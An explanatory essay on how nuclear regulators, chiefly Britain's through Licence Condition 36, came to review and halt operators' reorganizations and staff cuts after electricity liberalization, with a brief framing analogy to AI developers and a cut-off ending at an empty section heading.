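# Managing organizational change in nuclear power after electricity liberalization, and its lessons for AI developers

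## Why opening electricity markets became a nuclear safety question

In the nuclear industry, managing organizational change means reviewing changes to a company's structure, staffing, responsibilities or use of contractors for their effect on safety, much as engineers review a change to a pump or valve. Nuclear regulators began to press for such reviews in the 1990s. Governments were opening electricity generation to competition, often by selling state-owned companies, and the firms that ran reactors responded by cutting and rearranging their staff. Companies in other fields, including the developers of the most capable AI models, also reorganize under commercial pressure while handling something that could do serious harm.

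Opening electricity generation to competition is usually called liberalization, or deregulation in the United States. The term "deregulation" can mislead, because governments freed prices and markets but left the nuclear safety rules in force. The International Energy Agency (1999), which advises industrial countries on energy policy, reported that by 1999 nearly all of its member countries were reforming their electricity industries by introducing competition among generators and suppliers and opening access to the networks.

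### From guaranteed cost recovery to a market price

Before liberalization, an American electricity company was a regulated monopoly. It had the exclusive right to serve its area, and in exchange state commissions and a federal energy regulator closely controlled its rates, according to a fact sheet from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses American reactors. Those rates were meant to cover the company's costs. If the state commission accepted that a plant needed fifty more maintenance workers, customers paid for them.

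In a competitive market, a company can no longer automatically pass the cost of safety work on to its customers, as researchers from the University of Wisconsin and two consulting firms pointed out in *Effects of Deregulation on Safety* (2001), a study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The company earns only the market price for its electricity, so every dollar it spends reduces its profit.

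In 1988 the British government published a plan to break up and sell the Central Electricity Generating Board, the state body that ran the power stations of England and Wales. Ministers first planned to put the board's reactors into one large private company, because they thought a big company could carry the unknown costs of nuclear waste and of dismantling old plants. They could not settle the size of those costs in time, so they withdrew the reactors from the sale and placed them in two state-owned companies, Nuclear Electric and Scottish Nuclear. To shelter these companies from the new market, the government required regional electricity companies to buy all the nuclear power on offer. It also imposed a levy of roughly 10% on electricity from fossil fuels, and the levy supplied more than half of Nuclear Electric's revenue in 1990.

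The reactors then ran better than ministers had expected. In July 1996 the government floated the newer ones on the stock market as British Energy and kept the oldest, the Magnox stations, in public ownership. Privatization exposed British Energy to financial risk. The company asked the government for help in September 2002 and did not complete its financial restructuring until January 2005, according to the National Audit Office (2006), which audits British public spending. Ministers agreed to help because they considered the company of national strategic importance (National Audit Office, 2010).

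In the United States, private companies already owned most of the reactors, so liberalization changed how they earned money. Federal laws of 1978 and 1992 permitted the shift, and the states moved at different speeds. By February 2001, 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted measures to reduce or end control of retail prices, according to federal statistics cited in *Nuclear Power in Deregulated Markets* (2001) by the industry consultants Numark and MacDougall. Many plants carried "stranded costs", mainly construction debt that their owners could not expect to repay at market prices. State regulators let companies recover more of this debt than the industry had feared by allowing higher regulated rates during the transition.

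Independent power producers also bought almost half of the 103 US reactors, starting in the late 1990s (Davis and Wolfram, 2012, *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission must approve any transfer of a reactor's licence to a new owner, and requests for such transfers rose from two or three a year to an average of 15 a year in 1998 and 1999. Many reactors therefore got new owners at about the same time as they became exposed to price risk.

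### Why the savings came out of staffing

A nuclear plant has low fuel costs and high fixed costs compared with a plant that burns coal or gas. Cheaper coal and gas in several countries added to the pressure on nuclear operators, who looked for savings everywhere but above all in operation and maintenance, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Regulatory Challenges Arising from Competition in Electricity Markets* (2001), a report by senior regulators. Owners could save little on fuel, which is a small expense the plant cannot run without, and they owed the construction debt however well or badly the plant ran. Much of the spending on operation and maintenance is wages. In the United States, where most restructuring laws gave owners fairly assured recovery of past investment, owners came to compete largely on operating costs, according to an article for plant owners in the trade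 magazine Nuclear Engineering International.

A hypothetical plant shows the size of the incentive to cut staff. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that averages 90% of full output sells 1,000 × 8,760 × 0.9, or about 7.9 million megawatt-hours (MWh), in a year. Cutting 200 jobs that cost $100,000 each would save its owner $20 million a year, or about $2.50 per MWh. Numark and MacDougall report that in 2000 the head of Entergy, a large American reactor operator, called $30 per MWh a conservative market price. At that price, the saving would equal about 8% of the plant's revenue. They also cite a leading fuel supplier who thought generating costs would have to fall from $20 to $10 per MWh, and the job cuts would achieve about a quarter of that reduction.

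At $30 per MWh, a reactor at full power earns $720,000 a day, so 28 days of lost output would wipe out a year's saving from cutting the 200 posts. An owner who dismisses the people who keep the plant running therefore soon loses money, but one who dismisses people whose work prevents rare accidents may see no effect in the accounts for years. Much of the argument about competition and safety is about this difference. The industry's claim that safe plants are also profitable is strongest where a safety failing soon stops the reactor. Researchers working for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission likewise concluded that deregulation need not harm safety, especially where safety and productivity go together.

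Soon after its creation, British Energy announced a goal of cutting its staff by 25%. When the same researchers interviewed its managers in 1999 and 2000, it employed about 5,100 people and proposed to cut another 200 posts. It also gave more safety-related work to contractors. This lowered its overheads, but the researchers warned that it could weaken the company's control over that work.

Jobs were already declining before competition. The Central Electricity Generating Board had about 80,000 employees at its peak in 1967 and 47,400 in 1988, before any sale, and much of that fall came from replacing old, labour-intensive stations with larger modern ones. Operators could also cut too deeply without competition. Ontario Hydro in Canada laid up seven reactors in August 1997 with a backlog of maintenance and repairs, which Nuclear Engineering International attributed largely to cost cutting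 and the loss of experienced staff. Canada's market was not due to open until January 2000. Liberalization added a permanent reason to keep cutting and a penalty for operators that did not.

### Who answers for safety

The company that holds the licence for a nuclear site, called the licensee, is responsible for the site's safety. The regulator is the public body that grants the licence, inspects the site and enforces the rules. Selling the company or opening the market changes neither duty, but it may put people in charge of the licensee who know a lot about finance and little about reactors.

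Britain's nuclear regulator in the 1990s was the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, part of the Health and Safety Executive. It granted a single licence for a whole site, covering everything from construction to dismantling, and could attach conditions at its discretion. Breaching a condition was a crime. Licensees also had to produce a safety case, a documented argument, with evidence, that the plant was safe enough for its proposed use. American licensees file a similar document, the final safety analysis report.

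A safety case, the argument that a plant is safe, depends on people as well as equipment. It may assume that a certain number of trained operators will be available to deal with a fault. In 1999 British inspectors suggested in a draft audit that staffing at Sizewell B, the country's newest reactor, might become too low to handle a severe accident. Losing staff could weaken the safety case even if the equipment still matched its documents exactly.

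Safety culture is much harder for an inspector to measure than the number of operators on a shift. It is usually defined as the characteristics and attitudes, in organizations and individuals, that give nuclear safety issues the attention their significance warrants, as an overriding priority. This definition dates from 1991, and the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Improving Nuclear Regulation* (2009) repeats it. A round of redundancies can change employees' attitudes without altering any procedure, if those who remain conclude that they will lose their jobs for raising a problem.

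That definition came from the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel of experts that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA is the intergovernmental organization for the peaceful use of nuclear energy, and it publishes safety standards and guidance for its member states. INSAG later issued INSAG-18, which gives advice specifically on reorganizations. The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) is a smaller body within the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. The NEA had 27 members in 2001, and its Committee on Nuclear Regulatory Activities brings together senior officials from their national regulators.

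An operator can legally ignore this advice, including INSAG's reports, unless its national regulator has written the same requirements into a licence or rule. The NEA's regulatory booklets carry a notice that their opinions do not necessarily reflect the official views of the OECD or its member governments. The booklets have influence because the people who write them work as regulators in their own countries.

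### The warnings of 1998 and 2001

The committee addressed competition in the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Future Nuclear Regulatory Challenges* (1998), which looked ten years ahead and put preserving safety under economic pressure first among regulators' tasks. The agency's announcement, *NEA identifies future challenges facing nuclear regulators* (1998), listed electricity market deregulation, privatization and restructuring, and staff reductions among the issues that would need regulators' attention, with staff training under a separate heading. At this stage the committee was listing concerns, which also included ageing equipment and public pressure for openness.

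A year later it set up a task group on competition alone, with members from seven countries, including Britain and the United States. The group's 2001 report went further by describing how a sensible business decision, such as cutting staff and contracting out specialist work, could become a safety problem. The industry had long used contractors, and the regulators did not object to them as such. But if contractors do so much of the work that the remaining staff can no longer control it, the staff then stop understanding it, and the company eventually loses the core ability to manage the plant. The workers who stay may also come to believe that senior management puts economics first, and may not report safety problems.

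The task group also warned that volatile prices would tempt operators to keep a reactor running when electricity was most expensive, and that overtime could tire the workers who remained. Companies might pay for less safety research, share less with one another and lose track of why engineers had designed a plant as they did. Regulators would face demands to cut fees and drop requirements, and would need staff who understood finance and business management, whom few inspectorates had employed before. The year before British Energy sought its rescue, the group described an operator whose reactors run poorly and whose costs exceed the market price, until the regulator must ask whether the company can still afford to run them safely.

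The regulators presented these as possibilities. They also credited some operators with planning shutdowns better and working more efficiently, and judged it too early to say what the net effect on safety would be. On staffing, they said only that a regulator "may conclude that some controls over reductions in the operator's manpower are necessary". They noted that Britain had already adopted Licence Condition 36, which required operators to manage organizational changes and in some cases to get the regulator's agreement, but they did not recommend that other countries copy it.

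When a newspaper obtained the draft audit of British Energy's staff cuts, the British inspectorate defended its decision to look ahead while the stations were still operating within acceptable safety cases. "We cannot afford to wait until it is too late," it said in a statement printed by Nuclear Engineering International. According to Public Finance's *Inspector tries to allay nuclear safety fear* (2000), chief inspector Laurence Williams told members of parliament in March 2000 that he could see no difference between the behaviour of private and public nuclear operators, so hostility to private ownership does not explain the inspectorate's position.

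American regulators shared the worry about careless cost cutting but were more wary of obstructing the industry. Shirley Jackson, who led the NRC for much of the 1990s, argued that the safest plants also performed best economically, so the important questions were how a company became lean and whether it had a plan that kept safety first. Nils Diaz, another commissioner, wanted the agency to protect the public without unnecessarily impeding the industry's efforts to compete. The NRC relied mainly on inspection and on measures of how well each plant performed.

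Which side was right depends on whether a weakened organization gives warning in time. If performance slips gradually, a regulator can leave management to the company and step in when the figures worsen. If the loss shows only in an emergency, when someone needs knowledge that left with a retired engineer, earlier good results prove little. In *Safety and Deregulation* (Taniguchi 2002), Tomihiro Taniguchi, then a deputy director general of the IAEA, raised the limits of management by symptoms and performance at a European conference. He also asked whether output and safety would keep improving together. Regulators had to act without knowing whether they would get a warning in time. They could examine a reorganization before it happened and stop it if necessary, or leave it to the company and judge the results afterwards.

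## The British case for a power to stop reorganizations

British inspectors chose to examine reorganizations in advance and to hold the power to stop them. They did so after seeing two operators lose expertise they needed. These were British Energy, the privatized reactor company, and a public body in charge of an old research site at Dounreay, on the north coast of Scotland.

### Staff cuts under a company procedure

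British Energy ran its eight power stations through two subsidiaries, Nuclear Electric in England and Scottish Nuclear in Scotland, each of which held the licences for its own sites. Both had cut staff before the 1996 sale, and soon afterwards they began further cuts, called Vision 2000 in England and Route 21 in Scotland. In January 2000 a minister told Parliament that British Energy had shed just over 1,000 jobs since privatization (Hansard, 2000), which was roughly a sixth of its workforce if about 5,100 employees remained. *British Energy, AmerGen and U.S. Nuclear Safety*, by the American campaign group NIRS, gives a higher figure of some 20%, taken from a leaked draft of the inspectorate's audit.

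The company recognized that cuts on this scale could affect safety. In 1996 it issued a procedure for reviewing organizational changes, and a later version appears in the IAEA's *Managing change in nuclear utilities* (2001). Managers had to grade each change by its significance for safety, assess the risks and plan how to deal with them. The company wrote these rules itself, and its own managers decided whether they had complied.

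Inspectors examined the procedure in 1997 and early 1998, and the company amended it in response. The inspectorate was satisfied that managers who applied it rigorously would keep enough staff, but had doubts about using it on teams that earlier cuts had reduced. It planned to return in late 1998. Before it could, British Energy proposed to merge the technical teams of its two subsidiaries from 1 January 1999 while keeping both as separate licensees. The inspectorate allowed the boards and some functions unrelated to safety to merge, but withheld agreement to the rest until it had audited both companies.

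Inspectors had other reasons for an audit. They were unhappy with the quality of some safety reviews and technical advice, and the companies had failed to deliver promised plant modifications on time. Inspectors had followed up each problem separately, but the problems kept coming, and the inspectorate began to suspect a common cause.

### What inspectors found at Dounreay

The inspectorate had by then seen a badly weakened organization at Dounreay. The United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority owned the site, where it was dismantling three reactors and still reprocessing nuclear material. In May 1998 a digger cut a power cable and left the area that handled nuclear fuel without mains power for 16 hours, according to The Irish Times' *‘Chronic problems’ at nuclear plant*. The inspectorate and the Scottish Environment Protection Agency began an audit on 1 June. Its terms of reference, which a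 minister listed in Hansard (1998), included "the effects of contractorisation", meaning the transfer of work from employees to contractors.

The auditors' main finding was that over four years the authority had lost experienced staff, moved towards contract workers and blurred responsibility for health and safety, according to Business Insurance's *Dounreay safety deficient study* (1998). These changes had "so weakened the management and technical base at Dounreay" (quoted in The Independent's *Chronic safety faults at Dounreay*) that the site was badly placed to carry out its main task, decommissioning. The auditors made 143 recommendations.

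Nuclear Engineering International reported that the authority accepted that it needed a "culture change" but pointed out that the regulators had called the site "presently safe". Both judgments could be right, because a site can be safe today and still lack the people to take it apart safely over the following decades. Figures on its present condition would not reveal this shortage. The regulators later closed 89 of the recommendations, according to Nuclear Engineering International, while others concerned decommissioning and waste problems that would take many decades to resolve.

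Dounreay was publicly owned, and its reactors no longer produced electricity for sale. Inspectors therefore had evidence that a reorganization could leave a nuclear operator without enough in-house expertise even when there was no competition in the power market.

### The 1999 audit of British Energy

In March 1999 a core team of ten inspectors, led by a senior colleague, started work at the English company's technical centre in Gloucester. They then visited the Scottish company's centre in East Kilbride and the main contractors, and interviewed more than 250 people in confidence. The inspectorate published its report on 27 January 2000 (Hansard, 2000). The same campaign group soon filed a copy with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to try to stop British Energy's American joint venture from taking over a reactor in New Jersey.

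Both companies had planned their cuts on the assumption that they would have less work, for instance because a private owner could make fewer modifications to its plants. In England, the company cut its staff but its workload did not fall. Managers filled the gap with contractors, some of them former employees who had just left with severance pay, and the remaining staff had to supervise the contractors on top of their own jobs. The Scottish company kept people in their jobs until the planned work had fallen, but it had badly underestimated the amount of unplanned work. Some staff in both companies worked long overtime and did not record all of it, so managers had no reliable measure of the effort their existing work took, and the inspectors doubted the forecasts behind the cuts.

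The English company had never formally defined the minimum skills it had to keep. Several specifically nuclear subjects depended on one expert each, and the company struggled to replace those who left. The Scottish company did better, with a register of posts that needed suitably qualified and experienced people. But the register listed only contractors for some subjects and nobody for at least one. Neither company had a policy on which work contractors could do. The inspectors expected each to be an intelligent customer, an organization that keeps enough expertise to specify, understand and check the work it buys. At the English company, they found only one manager who had anything formally written down about that role.

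British Energy's change procedure had not prevented these losses. It required managers to finish certain planned steps, called enablers, before a change went ahead, but managers had been turning these into open-ended promises. A requirement to provide a trained replacement before someone left would become a commitment to provide training, and the person would leave with nobody ready to take over. In some cases managers signed the justification for a departure after the employee had gone. The inspectors had looked at only a small sample of records, so they could not tell how often this happened, but the sample was bad enough that they had no confidence in the rest.

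The inspectors made 103 recommendations in the 1999 audit. In the most drastic, they told both companies to stop their planned staff cuts until the companies could show that their workload forecasts were reliable and that their change procedures would not harm safety. The inspectors considered the problems significant over the medium to long term, but they did not think the stations were unsafe to run.

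The inspectors also found that staff at all levels were committed to safety, and they saw no sign that anyone was suppressing concerns. The companies had delayed some profitable work to finish safety projects, and some teams thought the cuts had made them more efficient. When the English company was down to one expert on graphite, the material that forms the core of most of its reactors, managers chose to spread the knowledge, and the graphite team grew. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Mike Low, managing director of British Energy Generation (the English company's new name), had complained that the leaked draft ignored such measures. The campaign group complained that the final version left out much of the detail behind the inspectors' conclusions.

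### Why staffing was the regulator's business

The inspectorate based its argument first on the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, which requires the licensee to be the "user" of the site. The inspectorate took this to mean the company in day-to-day control, whose own staff manage the plant. The licensee must also pay, up to a set limit, for injury or damage from a nuclear accident on its site, even if it was not at fault, and it cannot legally pass that liability to anyone else. It therefore has to control the hazard, which it cannot do if the only people who understand its safety case work for another company.

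The inspectors proposed a test of whether a company still had that understanding. They would ask a team whether it could do the work itself if the contractor disappeared, and then when it had last done so. A team that had spent ten years only managing contracts might have all the documents but be unable to apply them to a new fault. The inspectors held that records can preserve information, but that only experienced people can interpret it in a situation the records do not cover.

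Before granting British Energy's new licences in 1996, inspectors checked that the companies had enough people and suitable organizational structures. If a licensee could then cut its staff as it liked, the company running the reactors might soon be very different from the one that had passed the check. Another licence condition already required British licensees to control modifications to equipment, and losing the only person who understood a component could matter as much as changing the component.

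The case for acting in advance rested on how long it takes to rebuild lost expertise. A regulator that waits for poor results can order a company to rebuild a team, but training one may take years, and the English company had already found that it could not simply hire nuclear specialists. Inspectors also wrote that the harm from downsizing and contracting out is "not always immediately obvious". If they were right, a regulator that waited for poor results would often act after the staff had left.

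The argument for a legal power rested on British Energy's own record. The company had a procedure that the inspectorate had judged generally acceptable, and its senior managers knew about the trouble staff cuts had caused at nuclear companies elsewhere. Managers still relaxed the rules when someone's departure date arrived before the replacement was ready. The inspectors discovered this by ordinary inspection, before they had any special power over reorganizations, and the company responded constructively, so an opponent could argue that the power was unnecessary. But by the time they discovered it, the English company had already lost specialists it could not readily replace.

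### The five paragraphs of Licence Condition 36

Until then every British nuclear site licence had carried 35 standard conditions, covering matters such as training, emergency plans, safety cases and changes to plant. The inspectorate added a 36th, on organizational change, after the audit's fieldwork but before its report was published, and it took full effect in April 2000. According to British Energy's account, published by the IAEA, the inspectorate thought the subject too important to leave to the company's discretion.

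Under the first paragraph, a licensee must make and implement adequate arrangements to control any change to its structure or resources that may affect safety. A company whose managers ignored a good procedure would therefore be in breach of its licence.

The second paragraph requires the licensee to submit its arrangements, or any parts the regulator specifies, for approval. The third prohibits the licensee from changing the approved parts without the regulator's agreement. This prevents a company from loosening approved rules on its own halfway through a round of redundancies.

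The fourth paragraph requires the licensee to classify individual changes by significance, document why each proposed change is safe and, where appropriate, send the documents to the regulator. The regulator can then read the company's reasoning before anyone leaves and later compare it with what happened.

Under the fifth paragraph, the licensee must halt a reorganization if the regulator directs it to, and may not resume without the regulator's consent. The paragraph does not require the regulator to demonstrate a particular level of danger first, and it sets no time limit on the halt.

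Under the condition, most changes go ahead unless the regulator intervenes. British Energy needed the regulator's agreement for its most serious changes because the procedure it wrote to comply with the condition required it. The condition itself does not set staffing numbers or prescribe a model of organization.

### How British Energy graded its changes

British Energy revised its procedure to meet the condition, narrowing the review to nuclear safety and adding a top grade, A*. Under the second issue, dated December 2000, a manager who proposed a change first asked whether it could affect nuclear safety. If it could, and it altered the company's structure or resources, the manager graded it by the harm it might do if badly conceived or carried out.

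| Grade | Possible harm | Assessor | Approver | The inspectorate's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | As for A, and the change significantly alters the basis on which the company holds its licence | Director of health, safety and environment | Line director and executive director of operations, advised by a committee of the board | Must agree before the change goes ahead |
| A | Could seriously reduce the company's ability to operate safely and comply with its licence | Director of health, safety and environment | Line director and executive director of operations, advised by a committee of the board | Receives the proposal at least 28 days before the change |
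| B | Could reduce that ability significantly but not seriously | Director of health, safety and environment, or a nominee | Line director or head of function | Receives informal information; the company enters the change in a register at least 28 days ahead |
| C | Needs a written proposal to show that it has no significant effect | None | Line manager | Receives informal information where appropriate |

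The assessor had to check that managers had followed the process, that the planned organization met legal requirements, and that the proposal named the risks and the steps to control them. Under the procedure's guidance, assessors were not to decide whether a change was a good idea. If the change affected the safety division, the company was to find an assessor from outside it.

British Energy included examples to help managers choose a grade:

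- Outsourcing all technical support to a separate engineering company would be A*. The possible harm was serious, and the move would also transform the job of the executive director for engineering.
- Outsourcing the laundry for clothing worn in radioactive areas was B. A shortage of clean clothing could delay essential maintenance, and careless washing could spread contamination. However, the company could find another laundry in an emergency, and it thought serious consequences unlikely.
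- Releasing one employee with no safety duties, whose post a colleague would then fill, was C. Severance meant that a post would disappear somewhere along the chain of moves, so the manager had to show that this last post did not matter to safety either.

The proposal also had to list any enablers and countermeasures. A countermeasure is a fallback in case a foreseen risk appears during or after the change. Suppose a company's only specialist in radiation chemistry wants to leave. The enabler might be that a successor completes training and takes over the work before the specialist goes. The countermeasure might be a contract under which the specialist returns if the successor meets an unexpected problem. Under the procedure, managers could not substitute the contract for the training unless they carefully rethought the proposal. If the successor was not ready, the normal response was to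 delay the change.

For employees leaving on severance, the proposer and the approving director had to review the enablers well before the departure and record on a signed form whether each was complete. The safety division then had to check the paperwork for changes graded A*, A or B. These rules were aimed at the kind of slippage that the inspectors had found in 1999, but a director could still release someone with an enabler outstanding if suitable countermeasures were in place and recorded on the form.

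The company acknowledged a weakness in the grading in a note under its definitions. "There are no absolute definitions of grade", it wrote, and each grade rested on the judgment of the proposer and the acceptance of the approver. The proposer wanted the change to happen, and a lower grade meant less scrutiny. If a change was moved from A to B, the inspectorate no longer received a formal proposal.

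One of the company's own examples shows how much could depend on this judgment. When British Energy temporarily combined the posts of chairman and managing director, it accepted that the move could affect the whole business, including the resources for safety. But it graded the change B, because an experienced nuclear operator sat on the board and the safety director sat on the executive team. Those safeguards may well have been sound, but the company's confidence in them lowered the grade and so reduced the scrutiny that might have tested them. Elsewhere in the same procedure, less than a year after the audit report came out, the company called it "virtually inconceivable" that a significant mismatch between a plant's design and its safety case would go undetected.

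Several checks limited the danger. The safety director or a nominee assessed every change graded B or above, inspectors could consult the register during the 28 days, and the power to halt a change applied to every grade. For grades B and C, though, the system worked only if inspectors read the register and recognized when a change deserved a higher grade.

### Does the power intrude on management?

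Companies could object that deciding how many people to employ, and in what structure, is ordinary management. The IAEA guide that reprints the British documents gives this objection some support. It advises regulators to respect licensees' legitimate business practices and not to interfere unnecessarily, since the licensee has the primary responsibility for safety. A regulator that agrees to a reorganization may blur that responsibility, because the company can point to the agreement if the change goes wrong.

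Halting a reorganization can also do harm. The guide warns that badly handled redundancies distract the people who stay, and urges companies to end uncertainty as fast as they can. If the regulator suspends a reorganization, staff may wait months without knowing whether they will keep their jobs. British Energy wanted to merge its technical teams in January 1999, and a year later it still did not have the inspectorate's agreement.

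The regulator replies that the company keeps nearly all the decisions. It designs its own organization, writes its own procedure and grades its own changes, and its directors approve an A* proposal before the inspectorate sees it. The inspectorate judges only whether the company has adequately considered safety, not whether the change makes business sense. It had also said that it did not oppose the use of contractors as such. The IAEA's guide supports this position. It says that a regulator's strength lies in being competent to judge organizational changes and ready to act decisively, and that this need not mean dictating to companies.

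This answers the complaint about intrusion better than the complaint about delay. In British Energy's case, the inspectors had specific reasons to wait. Few staff below senior level knew what their new duties would be, and most work plans allowed no time for the extra load, including travel between Gloucester and East Kilbride. The company also caused part of the delay. It had first proposed to become a single licensee but postponed that for commercial reasons, which raised the awkward prospect of one licensee's employees advising on another licensee's reactors. Even so, an open-ended power to halt changes does harm when inspectors use it slowly or wrongly. How far its benefits outweigh that harm depends on whether reviewers can identify harmful changes beforehand, and it was too early for the British documents of 2000 to show that they could.

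### The condition today

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has since taken over the inspectorate's work. The condition now has six paragraphs, according to ONR's *LC 36*, a guide for inspectors published in April 2026. The new opening paragraph requires the licensee to provide and maintain adequate financial and human resources for safe operation. The original five follow with small changes of wording, so the power to halt a change is now in the sixth.

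The addition covers companies that decline without reorganizing, for example by leaving vacancies open or running short of money. The 2000 version applied only when a company made a change that could be graded. Inspectors do not normally examine finances on a routine visit, but under the guide they are to watch for indirect signs of trouble, such as unfunded safety improvements, persistent staff shortages and late maintenance. If the licensee cannot explain these, inspectors are to take the matter further, even where a parent company controls the budget.

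The guide also addresses problems that the early procedure left open. Licensees should grade a change by its "unmitigated" effect on safety, before counting any safeguards. Under that rule, British Energy could hardly have used the experienced operator on its board to justify a lower grade for combining its two top posts. Inspectors should look for "salami slicing", in which a company splits a large change into small ones that each attract little scrutiny. They should also check that change procedures cover the board and executive, and that directors are willing to delay a programme if problems arise and there is no fallback.

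Regulation now relies heavily on the nuclear baseline, a documented account of the structure, staff numbers and skills that a licensee needs to stay safe. British Energy had cut its staff without one. According to the April 2026 guide, a company should use its baseline to demonstrate that the organization is the right size, not simply write down its existing structure and assume that it is adequate. Inspectors must also check that the people in post can realistically do their jobs.

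ONR's revisions over the past few years have mostly refined its guidance. In 2024 it expanded its advice on large or complex reorganizations. *Organisational change* (2024) recommends strategy papers for these, and an overarching case above the individual changes. In January 2025 ONR added the need to identify the particular roles that make up the baseline to *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* (2025). It classed its April 2026 revision of the guide to the condition as a minor update for clarity.

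Nuclear companies have written their own guidance on meeting the condition. They formed a working group in 2008 to write a code of practice on baselines and organizational change, according to the Nuclear Institute's *Organisational Capability Working Group*. The code's successor, the Safety Directors Forum's *Nuclear Baseline and the Management of Organisational Change* (2025), is in its fourth issue and runs to 81 pages. The guidance is weak evidence that the companies welcome the condition, since they have to comply anyway, but it shows that they have learned to work with it.

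Other hazardous industries in Britain face lighter rules. Tait and Whitehead, safety engineers at the consultancy Atkins, write in *Organisational Change Management* (2017) that only nuclear companies must follow a strict regulatory framework for organizational change. This slightly overstates the difference, since they also explain that railway companies must assess the risks of any significant change, including organizational ones. Offshore oil and chemical companies have official guidance on organizational change and must revise their safety documents after significant changes.

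Dounreay's earlier troubles helped bring about the condition under which inspectors now examine its reorganizations. ONR's *Dounreay* (2023) reports that in August 2023 inspectors reviewed how the site was managing organizational change after joining another nuclear company, Magnox, and gave it a Green rating. ONR's *Dounreay* (2024) reports that they returned in May 2024, when the site had begun a new programme called Fit For the Future, to see whether the reorganization was affecting safety.

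## International guidance on reviewing a reorganization like a plant change

The IAEA and the NEA could recommend a method for reviewing reorganizations, but they could not give inspectors the kind of power that Licence Condition 36 gave inspectors in Britain. Under the method they recommended, the company reviews its own reorganization by a process like the one it uses for equipment changes, and the regulator checks that the process is sound and that managers follow it.

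Engineers who want to replace a safety valve generally start by describing the existing valve and saying what they want to change and why. They rank the change by the harm a mistake could do, analyse its effect on the safety case and ask someone independent to check the analysis. Then they fit the valve, test it and update the plant's records. Nuclear companies routinely handled equipment changes this way by the end of the 1990s, but the IAEA noted in its 2001 guide, *Managing change in nuclear utilities*, that they often changed their structure or staffing without any analysis or record.

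### From advice to requirement

The IAEA's 2001 guide is a handbook for managers at every level, from executives to section heads. People from eight countries, including a British inspector, helped write or review it during 2000, the year Licence Condition 36 took full effect. The IAEA distinguished changes that a company seeks, which tend to be many and small, from changes that others impose on it, such as privatization. Imposed changes tend to be few and large, and to cause more difficulty among the staff. A utility entering a competitive market had to handle both kinds at once.

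The largest changes start in boardrooms, and *Managing Change in the Nuclear Industry* (INSAG-18, 2003) was written for directors, senior executives and the senior regulators who hold them to account. The 12-page report comes from INSAG, the IAEA's advisory group. According to the IAEA's description, it discusses how change can make a high level of safety harder to maintain, and compares organizational changes with engineering changes, for which the industry already had well-established principles. It also lists issues for regulators to review when a licensee proposes to reorganize.

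A year later, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Managing and Regulating Organisational Change in Nuclear Installations* (2004) gave regulators fuller advice. It is the clearest short account of the method. Its main author was Craig Reiersen of the British inspectorate, and it represents a consensus of the member countries' experts on human and organizational factors.

All of this was advice. In 2006 the IAEA put the main idea into its safety standards, in the requirements numbered GS-R-3. The IAEA's *Managing Organizational Change in Nuclear Organizations* (2014) quotes the two relevant rules. A company must evaluate its organizational changes, classify them "according to their importance to safety" and justify each one. It must then plan, control, communicate, monitor, track and record their implementation "to ensure that safety is not compromised". The standards bind the IAEA in its own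 programmes, but, like its advice, they bind a company only where the national regulator adopts them.

Two supporting guides give more detail. The one issued with GS-R-3 in 2006 covers organizational change. As the IAEA later summarized it, a company should not accept any reduction in safety, even a brief one, without justification and approval, and someone independent should scrutinize major changes rigorously. The second, the IAEA's *The Management System for Nuclear Installations* (2009), adds recommendations specific to those installations.

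The 2014 report replaced the 2001 guide. It covers every kind of nuclear facility, not only power stations, and much of it is general management advice on leadership, communication and training. In 2016 the IAEA replaced GS-R-3 with GSR Part 2, *Leadership and Management for Safety*. Slides by the IAEA (2019) list GSR Part 2 first among the agency's standards on change, followed by the guides of 2006 and 2009.

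These documents agree closely, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because much of their content comes from the British nuclear industry. The international method is largely the British one, but it does not include the power to halt a change. British Energy's procedure fills more than a third of the 2001 guide. The 2014 report takes one of its two sample grading schemes, and its sample list of risks, from the British industry's code of practice. The 2001 guide also includes an example from Électricité de France, but that example covers company values and quality management and does not grade changes.

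### Recording what the organization does now

An invented example shows how the method works. A company that runs two reactors has an engineering group of 40. Sixteen of them do safety analysis, which means calculating how the plant would behave in a fault and whether it would stay within its safety case. The other 24 engineers design modifications and solve equipment problems. The company wants to hand the safety analysis to an outside engineering firm, release 12 of the analysts and keep four to deal with the contractor, which would shrink the group to 28.

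Before managers can judge this plan, they need a baseline of the people and skills that safety requires, which British Energy lacked when it cut its staff. In 2001 the IAEA compared the baseline's role for staff to that of the safety analysis report, which demonstrates that a plant's equipment is safe.

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency advised companies to put most effort into the parts of the organization that matter most to safety, so the baseline would cover the analysts in detail and the travel office hardly at all. Some regulators also expect the baseline to identify where the company depends on one person and to describe what it would do without that person. Companies can test the baseline against measurements such as overtime. For example, a baseline that lists 16 analysts as enough is wrong if they all work long overtime.

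A good baseline for the engineering group would include facts that no organization chart shows. One analyst may be the only person who understands the computer model used in the calculations for a major pipe break. The 16 may also take turns being on call for emergencies, each for one week in 16, which would become one week in four if only four people shared the duty. The IAEA pointed out in 2014 that safety documents can rest on hidden assumptions about how a company is organized. If the emergency plan assumes that an analyst will answer the telephone within an hour, releasing 12 of them changes the emergency plan too.

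The company then writes a statement of the change. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency wanted this statement to say what the change involves, why the company is making it, what it should achieve, and who will propose, check and agree to it. The IAEA added in 2014 that comparing several ways of reaching the goal may help. The company in the example might outsource only its routine calculations and keep the difficult ones.

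Once a company has written down its reason for the change, it can also check whether the change would save money. At $100,000 a post, releasing 12 analysts saves $1.2 million a year before paying the contractor. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling power at $30 per MWh loses that much revenue in less than two days of shutdown. In 2001 the IAEA attributed some enforced shutdowns, which required expensive recovery programmes, partly to companies' failure to weigh costs and benefits realistically before they changed how they ran a plant. It recommended including the cost of a possible shutdown from the start.

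### Grading a change by how badly it could go wrong

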